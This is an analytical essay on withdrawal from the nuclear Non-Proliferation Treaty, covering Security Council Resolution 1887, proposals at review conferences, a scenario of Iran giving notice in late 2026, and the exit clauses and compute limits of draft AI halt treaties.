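Snapback covered only one country and one deal. General rules on withdrawal could come from the Security Council, which can bind all states, or from the NPT review conferences, where the parties can agree on how to interpret and apply the treaty. The Council has adopted one general text that deals with withdrawal, Resolution 1887 of September 2009. The conferences have never adopted a recommendation on withdrawal, although governments have brought proposals to every conference since 2005.

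### The verbs of Resolution 1887

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1887 at a summit of heads of state and government chaired by President Obama. McGrath and Savvidis note in *UNSC Resolution 1887 Part 2* that its wording on withdrawal resembles Western proposals that the NPT parties had been unable to agree on. They describe the Non-Aligned countries then on the Council as moderates who could accept the wording.

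The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) prints Resolution 1887 next to Resolution 1540, and the two differ in legal force. In Resolution 1540, the Council stated that it was acting under Chapter VII and used "decides" to impose duties on every state. Resolution 1887 does not invoke Chapter VII, and none of its paragraphs on withdrawal and nuclear exports use "decides". Under paragraph 1, cases of non-compliance must come to the Council, "which will determine" whether each one threatens the peace. Goldschmidt had asked the Council two years earlier to make that determination in advance, but it chose to decide case by case.

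The resolution's main commitment on withdrawal is in paragraph 17, where the Security Council "undertakes to address without delay any State's notice of withdrawal from the NPT". This commits only the Council, not the departing state, and nobody can enforce it. It sets no specific deadline, and "address" could mean voting on sanctions or just holding a short private meeting. In 2003 the Council first met on North Korea's withdrawal three months after the announcement. That delay would have broken the promise had it been in force, but the private meeting, followed by a few remarks to reporters, might well have counted as addressing the notice.

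The undertaking still has some value, because a member that wants a meeting can cite it and an opponent cannot veto the agenda. ElBaradei had asked in 2004 for an automatic Council review "at a minimum", and the undertaking roughly provides that. No state has given notice of withdrawal since 2009, so the undertaking remains untested.

The Council also undertook to consider the events that the departing state gives as its reasons. In the old dispute over who may judge those reasons, the Council thus claimed a right to examine them but no power to approve or refuse the withdrawal. McGrath and Savvidis think the reference to these events matters because most governments picture a departing state as another North Korea, already in breach or planning to build weapons. A state that had kept every rule might instead leave because of a real danger or a rival's violations. Paragraph 17 covers both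 kinds of state, so the Council would at least have to hear the case of one that had complied.

In the same paragraph, the Council "affirms" that a state remains responsible under international law for violations it committed before it left the treaty. The affirmation adds no duty. McGrath and Savvidis call it a reminder and a political statement, which is fair, since the Vienna Convention already leads to the same result. It does make it harder for a departing government to claim that leaving ended its responsibility for earlier breaches, but the Council did not specify a remedy or name anyone to rule on whether a breach took place.

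In paragraph 18 the Council "encourages" suppliers, but does not require them, to make a right of return a condition of nuclear exports. McGrath and Savvidis trace the wording to section 123 of the American Atomic Energy Act, under which the right arises if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement. The Council left out the explosion trigger and added a finding of non-compliance by the IAEA Board. With such a clause, a supplier could have demanded its goods back from North Korea on 1 April 1993, when the Board made that finding and the country was still a party to the treaty. As in American law, leaving the NPT triggers the right only indirectly, by ending the safeguards agreement.

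In paragraph 20, the Council "urges" suppliers to require that safeguards continue on the goods they sell, and on any special nuclear material made with them, if the buyer ends its safeguards agreement. McGrath and Savvidis think the change from "encourages" to "urges" may show that the Council cared more about this point, but neither word creates a legal duty. The paragraph also does not cover anything a state built for itself, so it would not have applied to the plants that produced North Korea's plutonium.

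### Did suppliers change their terms?

McGrath and Savvidis wrote that they would not be surprised if the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted these practices together. There is little sign that the members did so. The group's rule on recovering goods predates the resolution, and the group's published history records no later change to that rule. It is weaker than paragraph 18 because it applies only once safeguards have ended, whereas paragraph 18 would let a supplier act as soon as the IAEA Board found a breach.

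In 2022 and again in 2026, a group of twelve states proposed that the NPT parties encourage suppliers to require a right of return, copying the wording of paragraph 18 both times. The group probably would not have needed to ask if the clause had become standard. Individual suppliers may have tightened their own contracts, which they do not always publish.

The proposal for safeguards that continue after withdrawal fared slightly better. By 2015, officials from several supplier governments had told Goldschmidt that their governments planned to require such safeguards for enrichment and reprocessing technology. However, these governments were applying the suppliers' own guidelines, and it is unclear whether the Council's urging influenced them.

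### Withdrawal at the review conferences

In paragraph 17 the Council also noted that the NPT parties were still discussing how they might respond collectively to a notice of withdrawal. That discussion is part of the treaty's review process. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, explains that under Article VIII of the treaty and a 1995 decision, the parties meet every five years, after several preparatory sessions, to assess how the treaty is working and where it should go next.

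The 2005 conference was the first after North Korea announced its withdrawal, and Germany, the European Union and the United States all brought proposals on withdrawal. Delegations spent much of the four weeks arguing over the agenda and the programme of work. The conference ended without any substantive agreement, so the parties took no position on the proposals.

The 2010 conference adopted a final document, the last one to date. The parties agreed on one part of it, a plan of 64 actions, none of which deals with withdrawal. The other part is an article-by-article review, which the conference president issued on his own responsibility and the parties merely noted. The review lists the right to withdraw and the duty to give notice as common ground. It attributes the ideas about liability, consultations and return clauses to "many" or "numerous" states, and it records that views diverged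 on how the right to withdraw relates to other international law. Supporters and opponents of these ideas can therefore both cite the review, either as evidence of wide backing or as evidence that the parties did not agree.

Supporters assembled their largest coalition in 2015, when 39 states sponsored a working paper on withdrawal at the NPT Review Conference. The sponsors were the European Union's 28 members at the time, along with Armenia, Australia, Belarus, Canada, China, Georgia, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They included all five nuclear-weapon states but no state from Africa, Latin America, the Arab world or South-East Asia. The sponsors built on a paper that Russia and Ukraine had submitted together in 2010.

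They adopted the European Union's 2005 rule for counting the three months and asked the departing state to give reasons that were as detailed and specific as possible. They also wanted the parties to request an urgent meeting of the IAEA Board and a final inventory of everything under safeguards in the departing state. The inventory would give suppliers and any later inspectors a baseline, but inspectors could complete it only if they still had access, which North Korea had ended before it announced its withdrawal.

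Elsewhere the 2015 paper is milder than the European one. The European Union had wanted the parties to affirm that a withdrawal could threaten international peace, but the 2015 paper left that out. It asked the Security Council only to "hold consultations", less than the Council had promised in Resolution 1887. The sponsors did not explain the softer wording, but it was probably needed to win Russian and Chinese support.

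The next attempt came from the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve non-nuclear-weapon states. Its members are Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and Türkiye, three countries in the Americas (Canada, Mexico and Chile), three in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, Australia and the Philippines), and Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Chile, Nigeria, the Philippines and the Emirates also belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, so support for consequences extends beyond the nuclear powers and their allies.

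The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Consequences of the exercise of the right of withdrawal* (2022) takes a firmer position on defective notices than the 2015 paper. The Initiative's twelve member governments wanted the parties to declare that a notice is "not valid" unless it meets every requirement of Article X. By that standard, North Korea could not have left on one day's notice, though the lawyers Asada and Kirgis take the opposite view. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that other parties do not accept North Korea's exit as legally valid, which is consistent with the twelve governments' position. The governments that keep the treaty's records were less united on this in 2003.

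The twelve also pointed out that a state leaving the NPT remains bound by its other treaties, including those that set up nuclear-weapon-free zones. A Latin American or African government that left the NPT, for example, would still be bound not to acquire nuclear weapons unless it also left its regional treaty. This does not help with North Korea and Iran, the two states that cause most concern, because neither belongs to such a zone and the one proposed for the Middle East does not exist.

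Two years later, the title of the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) listed withdrawal last among seven subjects, which included nuclear testing and nuclear security. The group used the word "discouraging" for its approach to withdrawal.

Withdrawal received even less attention by 2026. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) discusses it only in the last four of its 97 numbered paragraphs, under the heading "Miscellaneous". The members kept liability, continuing safeguards and the right of return, but dropped the statement about invalid notices, the call for consultations and the reference to the Security Council's role.

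| | Resolution 1887 (2009) | 2015 paper | 2022 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a notice | Council undertakes to address it without delay | Parties and Council consult, IAEA Board meets | Parties try to dissuade the state, Council addresses the notice | None |
| Liability for earlier breaches | Affirmed | Restated | Restated | Restated |
| Right of return | Encouraged | Suppliers "could" require it | Encouraged | Encouraged |
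| Continuing safeguards | Urged for supplied goods | Recommended for all peaceful material and plants | Recommended for goods and information acquired before withdrawal | Recommended for material and facilities |
| No further nuclear supply | Not mentioned | Parties should consider it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Adopted? | Yes, by the Council | No | No | No |

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, circulated a first draft of the 2026 outcome document early and revised it several times. An online comparison of the first two versions, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), shows a two-paragraph section on Article X with no substantive change between 6 and 13 May. The comparison is user-generated and labelled as unverified, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, delegations were not disagreeing much about withdrawal that week.

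The last draft, CRP.2/Rev.4, was shorter. The United Nations account lists its themes as nuclear disarmament, non-proliferation, the Middle East, peaceful uses and the review process, and withdrawal is not among them. Viet never put the draft forward for adoption, so it has no standing as an agreement.

### The case against new conditions

Iran and other Non-Aligned states argued before the 2010 conference that withdrawal deserved no special attention. McGrath and Savvidis reviewed the working papers of that period and found objections that the Western proposals would reinterpret the treaty and bypass its amendment procedure. Both objections rest on the view that withdrawal is a sovereign right, which the other parties may not retroactively make harder to exercise.

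Supporters of these proposals accept that states have a right to withdraw. The 39 sponsors of 2015 called it a sovereign right and wrote that they did not seek to amend Article X.1. The twelve governments of 2022 wrote that they did not want to "revise or alter" it, and accepted that a state that has met all the requirements for withdrawal is no longer bound by the treaty. Supporters argue that the consequences have other legal bases, which still apply after a state leaves the NPT. A supplier's claim to its reactor fuel rests on a contract, and liability for a hidden enrichment plant rests on the general law of state responsibility.

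This partly answers the objection a government may raise, that other states have made its right to withdraw worthless if it must shut its power stations to leave. The government accepted those power stations on the understanding that it would stay under inspection, and its suppliers would not have sold them otherwise. The objection is much fairer when new terms are applied to goods the state bought years ago under a contract that did not contain them.

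The worry that review conferences could in effect amend the treaty has more substance than supporters allow. A review conference cannot change the treaty's text, but Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements among the parties about its meaning. A recommendation adopted by consensus might qualify as one. If the parties had endorsed the 2022 statement that an incomplete notice is not valid, they would have helped settle a question that Article X.1 leaves open, without ratification by any parliament.

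This objection does not apply to return clauses in future contracts or to a promise by the Council to meet, because neither changes the treaty. The 2015 recommendation that all of a departing state's peaceful plants "should" stay under safeguards is harder to defend, because it would cover plants the state built itself and, like the European version, is hard to reconcile with Article 70 of the Vienna Convention. The recommendation is harmless as a request, but it would add a new obligation if read as a statement of what the treaty already requires.

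Non-Aligned governments also object to who would be in charge. Many of them insist that the IAEA is the "sole competent authority" to decide whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement, since they trust its technical judgement more than a political one by the Security Council. In Resolution 1887 the Council claimed "primary responsibility" for dealing with threats to the peace, which McGrath and Savvidis read as leaving the Agency's role unclear. They report similar suspicion of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which many developing countries see as restricting trade that Article IV promises them. The group's 2008 waiver for India increased that suspicion, because it opened nuclear trade to a country outside the NPT while treaty members faced proposals for extra conditions on their own purchases.

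The disarmament objection is older and broader. A United Nations record of the 2024 preparatory meeting shows that Indonesia, on behalf of the Non-Aligned parties, and the Arab Group both put disarmament first. At the close of the 2026 conference, Iran's delegate called the refusal of the United States, Britain, France and their allies to eliminate nuclear arsenals "a manifest violation of their obligations". The objection is partly about bargaining, because the nuclear powers want tighter rules on leaving, and a government that agrees to them without getting disarmament in return gives up one of the few things it can trade.

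The drafting in 2026 gave this objection more support. According to the United Nations account, the last draft omitted the first draft's language on the urgency of disarmament, no first use, and a successor to New START, the American-Russian arms treaty that expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* quotes Daryl Kimball accusing the five nuclear powers of "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" against other delegations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the five were wrong to assume others would keep their non-proliferation promises while disarmament made no progress.

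The twelve-country initiative has the most credible reply, since none of its members has nuclear weapons. It wants disarmament as well as consequences for withdrawal, and in its 2026 paper it gave 38 paragraphs to disarmament and wrote that progress had stalled. In a 2022 paper, it defended its withdrawal proposals as protection for the parties that remain. This is reasonable, because when a state leaves to build a bomb, the first countries in danger are usually its neighbours, most of which have no nuclear weapons. In the 2022 paper, it also asked diplomats to address the "legitimate security needs" of everyone directly involved, which presumably includes the state that wants to leave.

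### Consensus and amendment

McGrath and Savvidis explain why similar wording could pass in the Security Council and fail among the treaty's parties. The nuclear-weapon states have "home court advantage" in the Council, where they drafted Resolution 1887, while Non-Aligned states have a majority in the General Assembly. Review conferences work by consensus, so neither group has an advantage there.

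Consensus means that no participating state formally objects, so a delegation can stay silent about a paragraph it dislikes. But any one of some 190 parties can block the whole document, including a party whose conduct the document criticises.

The conferences' standing rules of procedure allow votes on matters of substance. Delegates must first exhaust every effort to reach consensus, and the president must then delay the vote for 48 hours. Adoption requires a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, and that majority must include more than half of the states participating in the conference. No conference has adopted its final document this way. Nuclear-weapon states would have reason to fear being outvoted on disarmament, and a document they had voted against would do little to change their policies.

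A text on withdrawal might fail even if it were put to a vote. The Non-Aligned Movement has about 120 members, nearly all of them NPT parties, and they could defeat the text on their own if they voted together. The membership of the twelve-country initiative suggests that they might not vote together, but nobody has counted the likely votes.

Reaching consensus is also slow. The draft that failed in 2022 had 187 paragraphs reviewing the past and 102 looking ahead, according to *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026). In the final week of the 2026 conference, Viet asked delegates to comment on his second revision in order, from the beginning. After two full sessions, they had not finished the preamble. At that pace, a topic that is the top priority of only a few delegations is easily cut.

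A formal amendment to Article X would be binding and therefore much stronger, but it is far harder to achieve. Under Article VIII of the NPT, any party may propose an amendment, and the governments that keep the treaty's records must call a conference on it if a third of the parties (64 of 191) ask for one. Approval requires a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party that was on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors when the amendment was circulated. Each of these states can block the amendment at the vote and again at ratification, because it enters into force only after a majority that includes all of them has ratified it. In the United States, ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, whose concerns led to the withdrawal clause.

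Even a successful amendment would bind only the states that ratified it. A government that wanted to keep its freedom to leave could decline to ratify and remain a party on the old terms. The states the new terms were meant for would be among the least likely to accept them.

Supporters therefore have good reason to avoid amending the treaty, as the 2015 sponsors and Goldschmidt both did. Their alternative, a consensus recommendation, needs no ratification but creates no treaty obligation. It would mainly have given suppliers and Council members agreed language to cite.

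### Why the conferences failed

Three review conferences in a row, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without an outcome document. Governments could not agree on withdrawal, but that disagreement did not cause the conferences to fail.

In 2015 the final dispute was over the Middle East, where Egypt and other Arab states had long pressed for a conference on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 it was over Ukraine, including the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had seized. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026) names the United States as a notable objector in 2015 and Russia as the state that blocked the text in 2022. Both countries had sponsored the 2015 paper on withdrawal, so they supported consequences for leaving, but they gave up whatever the drafts contained on the subject for something they cared about more.

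The 2026 conference came closer to agreement. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes a last draft with only one paragraph still in brackets, which usually mark disputed text. That paragraph expressed concern about unresolved breaches of safeguards and ended by stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

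Viet could have forced one side to object in public by tabling the draft, but he chose not to. The United States said afterwards that it had been ready to join a consensus on the last draft and accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. Viet called the Iran paragraph "a very important reason" for the failure but said there had been difficulties with more than one section. Elbahtimy agrees that other disputes could also have prevented agreement on the text, and adds that by then many of the treaty's usual supporters were indifferent to whether it passed.

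The bracketed paragraph concerned Iran's conduct as a party to the treaty and would not have put any condition on withdrawal. Unlike the states that blocked consensus in 2015 and 2022, Iran also opposes new rules on withdrawal, but that is a separate dispute.

The 2010 conference is better evidence of what the parties could agree about withdrawal. No dispute blocked that conference's final document, and the parties adopted a long action plan, but on Article X they only recorded their different views. An agreement on the Middle East, Ukraine or Iran would have allowed the later conferences to adopt a final document too, but the 2010 result suggests that its passage on withdrawal would have said little.

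A separate agreement on withdrawal could survive a dispute over some other paragraph, but a similar attempt on a less divisive subject failed in 2026. On the last day of that year's review conference, the United States proposed adopting seven paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision, and Japan supported it. Russia rejected the idea, China objected to picking parts out of a package, and Viet found no consensus. The next review conference will meet in New York in 2031.

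## What would happen if Iran gave notice today?

The next review conference is more than four years away, so a state that gives notice before then will leave under the current rules. Iran is the obvious candidate, since members of its parliament have introduced withdrawal bills and the IAEA Board has reported it to the Security Council. As of early December 2026, Iran had not given notice.

### From the non-compliance finding to the Security Council

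The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian news site's Persian version of a confidential IAEA report, describes what followed. The United States struck three facilities on 22 June, and the Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, replied that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran and the IAEA signed an inspection deal in Cairo that September, but Iran declared it over on 20 November.

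A second war began on 28 February 2026. By late March, attackers had hit the Natanz enrichment site once and fired at the area around the Bushehr power plant at least three times, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*.

In 1993 the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on the same day it found the country in breach, but with Iran it took fifteen months. The Board had a duty to report the finding, but ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three times that the Board put the report off. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters story, gives the result as 23 in favour and three against (Russia, China and Niger), with eight abstentions.

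The referral imposed no penalty. NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* recounts that the Board's first referral of Iran, in February 2006, led to a Council demand in July and sanctions in December. Russia and China voted for those sanctions. This time they joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

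The Council took up the referral on 27 October. It adopted the agenda with eleven votes in favour, Russia and China against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (Anews 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*). Grossi told the meeting that Iran was withholding the information and access he needed to verify its nuclear material, and that his inspectors were working only at Bushehr. News accounts of the meeting mention no draft resolution, and the Council does not appear to have acted on the referral since. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany returned to the IAEA Board and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

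### Parliament's bills and the government's position

The first bill to take Iran out of the NPT came a month into the 2026 war. Malek Shariati, a member of parliament from Tehran, announced on 28 March that he and his colleagues had submitted it with "triple urgency", the fastest procedure. The bill would also repeal the law that implemented the 2015 nuclear deal and endorse a new partnership on peaceful nuclear technology with friendly states such as the BRICS members. But parliament had not met since the war began, as Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) pointed out, so the urgency had no practical effect.

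Lawmakers tried again after the referral. On 20 September, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that they had submitted a withdrawal bill to the board that runs parliament's business. Nine days later the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said parliament would consider withdrawal (Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026)). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called on the authorities to discuss leaving the treaty.

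The government has not backed withdrawal. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said on 23 November that the ministry had received no decision to leave and that Iran remained a party (TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*). The same day Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said that once the state had decided, lawmakers would urgently pass a law to provide the legal framework (TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran could reconsider its membership if American and Israeli actions continued (Sputnik's *Iran Says US and Israel Could Push Tehran Towards NPT Exit* (2026)). For now, the bills are mainly a warning. Even if parliament passed one, the three-month notice period would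 not start until Iran sent its notice abroad.

### Day 0 to day 90

If Iran gave notice on 7 December 2026, the three-month notice period would end on 7 March 2027. Iran could not copy North Korea's one-day exit, because it has no earlier notice to resume.

On day 0 Iran would have to send the notice to every other party, including the United States, and to the Security Council. Article X.1 does not require it to tell the IAEA. Iran would surely cite the bombing of its nuclear sites as the extraordinary events behind its decision. The bombing relates to the treaty's subject far more clearly than the military exercise that North Korea cited in 1993. Dean Rusk had also counted the outbreak of war among the possible grounds for withdrawal.

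Iran would have more trouble showing good faith. Ebrahim Rezaei, the spokesman for Azizi's committee, said in March that Iran still did not seek nuclear weapons. But governments that wanted to challenge the notice would quote another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh, who has argued that if Iran changes its nuclear doctrine, it should build a bomb first and leave the treaty afterwards (Outlook India's *Iran Reaffirms NPT Commitment As Hardliners Push For Nuclear Bomb*).

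The Council promised in Resolution 1887 to address any notice "without delay". Russia and China could not veto a meeting, but they could argue about it, and the Council took 48 days to meet on the September referral. At that pace it would first discuss the notice on 24 January, more than halfway through the notice period. By then, three of the eleven members that voted for October's agenda (Denmark, Greece and Panama) would have left the Council, as their terms end on 31 December. The remaining eight would need at least one of the five new members to reach the necessary nine votes.

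The veto would matter once somebody proposed a binding decision, such as ordering Iran to keep admitting inspectors after day 90 or adding to the sanctions. Russia or China would very probably block either, even though they may not want Iran to leave. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the NPT a cornerstone of non-proliferation and said Russia was not interested in an Iranian exit, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Багаи*. A resolution that merely asked Iran to reconsider, as Resolution 825 asked North Korea in 1993, might therefore pass. It would need careful wording, because the United States could veto a text that condemned the air strikes and Russia could veto one that treated the restored UN sanctions as valid.

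The IAEA Board has already used its main power by referring Iran to the UN Security Council. It could still ask for a special inspection or suspend technical assistance. Iran already owes inspectors full access and would continue to owe it until 90 days after giving notice, but it has kept them out of the bombed sites since June 2025.

Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement would end ninety days after Iran gave notice. Inspectors would lose access to Bushehr, the only site where they are now working. They would also lose the legal right to inspect Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, where Iran already prevents inspections.

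Losing that right would still matter. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. If Iran left the treaty, the IAEA could no longer demand an answer under the safeguards agreement. An older, item-specific agreement on the Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States supplied in the 1960s, would probably come back into force, but it would not cover the enrichment plants.

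One wider obligation might survive withdrawal. Resolution 1737 of 2006, one of the six that snapback restored, orders Iran to suspend enrichment and to give the IAEA the access it needs to verify the suspension. That order rests on the UN Charter, so leaving the NPT would not end it. If snapback was valid, Iran is already under much the same kind of order that Goldschmidt wanted for every violator, and would remain under it on day 91. Russia, China and Iran hold that the order lapsed in October 2025. They and the states that consider snapback valid would therefore disagree about whether Iran could lawfully enrich uranium at all, as well as about penalties.

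### What suppliers could reclaim

Suppliers have no claim to most of what Iran would need for a bomb. The table sorts Iran's main holdings by origin. How much of this survived the attacks is uncertain.

| Holding | Origin | Could a supplier reclaim it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr reactor | Begun by a West German company in the 1970s, completed by Russia under a 1995 contract | By Russia in principle, but only by dismantling it |
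| Bushehr fuel, fresh and spent | Russia | Yes |
| Tehran Research Reactor | United States, 1960s | Doubtful, because the sale came before the 1978 American law on return |
| Centrifuges | Built in Iran from designs and parts that came through the Khan smuggling network | No |
| Uranium enriched up to 60 per cent | Enriched in Iran | No, or not in practice |

Russia has the best claim to the fuel. It agreed with Iran in 2005 to supply Bushehr and take the spent fuel back. But Grossi told the Council that the operators expect to move spent fuel into a new dry store early in 2027, which suggests that at least some of it will not leave for Russia soon. The reactor would be harder to recover. The 1995 contract predates the suppliers' rule on recovering goods, so it may contain no promise to return anything. Russia would also have to want the plant closed, even though the plant buys Russian fuel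 and services.

Stopping new deliveries would be simpler, and the suppliers' guidelines would call for it once Iran's comprehensive safeguards lapsed. Bushehr would eventually run out of fuel unless Russia ignored the guidelines or the group granted a waiver. The plant provides only a small share of Iran's electricity, so the loss would hurt Iran but not be decisive.

The enriched uranium is a greater danger than anything at Bushehr. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, and nobody outside Iran has verified the stock since. According to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, that amount is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further, and the IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. Libnanews points out that the IAEA's inability to account for the uranium is not evidence that Iran has diverted it.

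Some of the natural uranium used to make this stock came from abroad. Iran bought uranium concentrate from South Africa decades ago, and received more natural uranium under the 2015 deal in exchange for enriched material. A supplier might claim the material Iran made from its uranium, but could hardly show which kilograms those were. No supply contract covers the smuggled centrifuge technology.

A right of return would therefore cover the reactor that inspectors can still visit, but not the material they cannot find. Item-specific agreements like those Goldschmidt proposed would also have covered the enrichment plants, but only if Iran had signed them before it considered leaving.

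### What is left to threaten Iran with?

Iran is an extreme case of a state with little left to lose by leaving the treaty. It already faces restored UN sanctions, American sanctions that reach foreign companies, and a naval blockade. Its enemies have bombed its nuclear sites in two wars. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), called the board's referral "an exercise in futility", because Russia and China would stop Western pressure in the Council. The same reasoning applies to any new UN penalty for withdrawal.

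Russia and China have more to withhold. Iran depends on both for diplomatic protection, and on Russia for reactor fuel. If they told Iran privately that this help would stop on the day it gave notice, the threat would put more pressure on Iran than another Western resolution. But this would be a political choice that no rule obliges them to make. Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国* (2026) reports Baghaei as saying that Iran consults both governments but makes its own decisions about its security. A spokesman would be expected to say that, so it is weak evidence of how Iran would respond to a real threat from Moscow.

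The United States also threatens further attack. President Trump asked in a Fox News interview in late October, "Do I make a deal, or do I finish them off?" (NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*). This threat is a flawed way to keep Iran in the treaty, because Iran's leaders have said renewed attacks might make them leave. Carrying it out too early would remove their reason for restraint.

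The remaining option is to offer rewards. If Iran received sanctions relief only as an inspected NPT member, it would have something to lose by withdrawing. President Masoud Pezeshkian told Fox News in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. But the two sides are far apart on terms. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has called giving up the enriched uranium a "red line", according to *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial hostile to Iran. Some of the relief would also have to come from the United States, which left the last deal.

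### Did membership fail to protect Iran?

Supporters of withdrawal argue that Iran accepted inspections and was bombed anyway. Ebrahim Rezaei wrote in March that the NPT "has neither protected our country from attacks by nuclear powers" nor prevented repeated strikes. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said in November that the IAEA cannot demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Iran's mission in Vienna has claimed that inspectors' findings could help an enemy choose targets.

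This is mostly wrong as a matter of law. The NPT contains no promise to protect a member's facilities, and neither the treaty nor the safeguards agreement makes inspections depend on a political statement by the IAEA. In Tabnak's version of the November report, Grossi also says that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter and the IAEA's statute. Iran wants a condemnation of two named governments, and this general principle falls short of that, but it does address such attacks.

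The argument is much stronger as a complaint about fairness. A nuclear-weapon state, which also helps keep the treaty's records, bombed facilities under IAEA safeguards, and its veto protects it from any Security Council penalty. Other governments without nuclear weapons may question whether membership is worthwhile. Iran has asked the IAEA's General Conference to consider prohibiting attacks on safeguarded facilities. Such a ban would address the problem more directly than leaving the treaty would.

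The usual reply is that openness protects a state better than secrecy. The Jewish Press editorial calls transparency "the surest protection against attack". That is hard to accept without qualification, because inspectors were still working in Iran when Israel struck in June 2025. The editorial's defenders could fairly answer that Iran had not been open, because it had left the uranium traces unexplained for years and enriched uranium far beyond any plausible civilian need.

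Inspections did not prevent the attacks, but withdrawal would probably make another one more likely. Israel and the United States already cannot account for the enriched uranium, so they would read a notice as a decision to build a weapon, and the three-month notice period would give them time to act before the exit took effect. Iran is in a poor position to risk another attack. Grossi told the Council that the IAEA had seen no work to rebuild the damaged nuclear facilities since June 2025 (Okaz's *الوكالة الذرية*), though satellites and other outside sources might miss a small underground plant.

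Bakhshayesh's plan to build the bomb first and withdraw later would avoid this period of exposure. It would also defeat every penalty triggered by a notice of withdrawal, because Iran would already have the bomb when it gave notice.

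## What do draft AI halt treaties say about a state that leaves?

The drafters of an AI halt treaty can write consequences for leaving into its exit clause, whereas governments that want them for the NPT have to add them to a clause that negotiators settled in 1968. Of four AI treaty proposals that researchers published between 2023 and 2026, only one includes consequences in its exit clause, and its terms are harsher than any that governments have proposed for the NPT.

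### What a halt would restrict

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, published the most detailed draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop every state from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

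Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits training computation, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Parties would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Parties would also ban some research, because better algorithms reduce the computation that a given ability requires. These limits would affect ordinary commercial work. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

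To enforce the limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. A state that left the treaty with a thousand H100s, a modest stock, could reach it in about twelve days.

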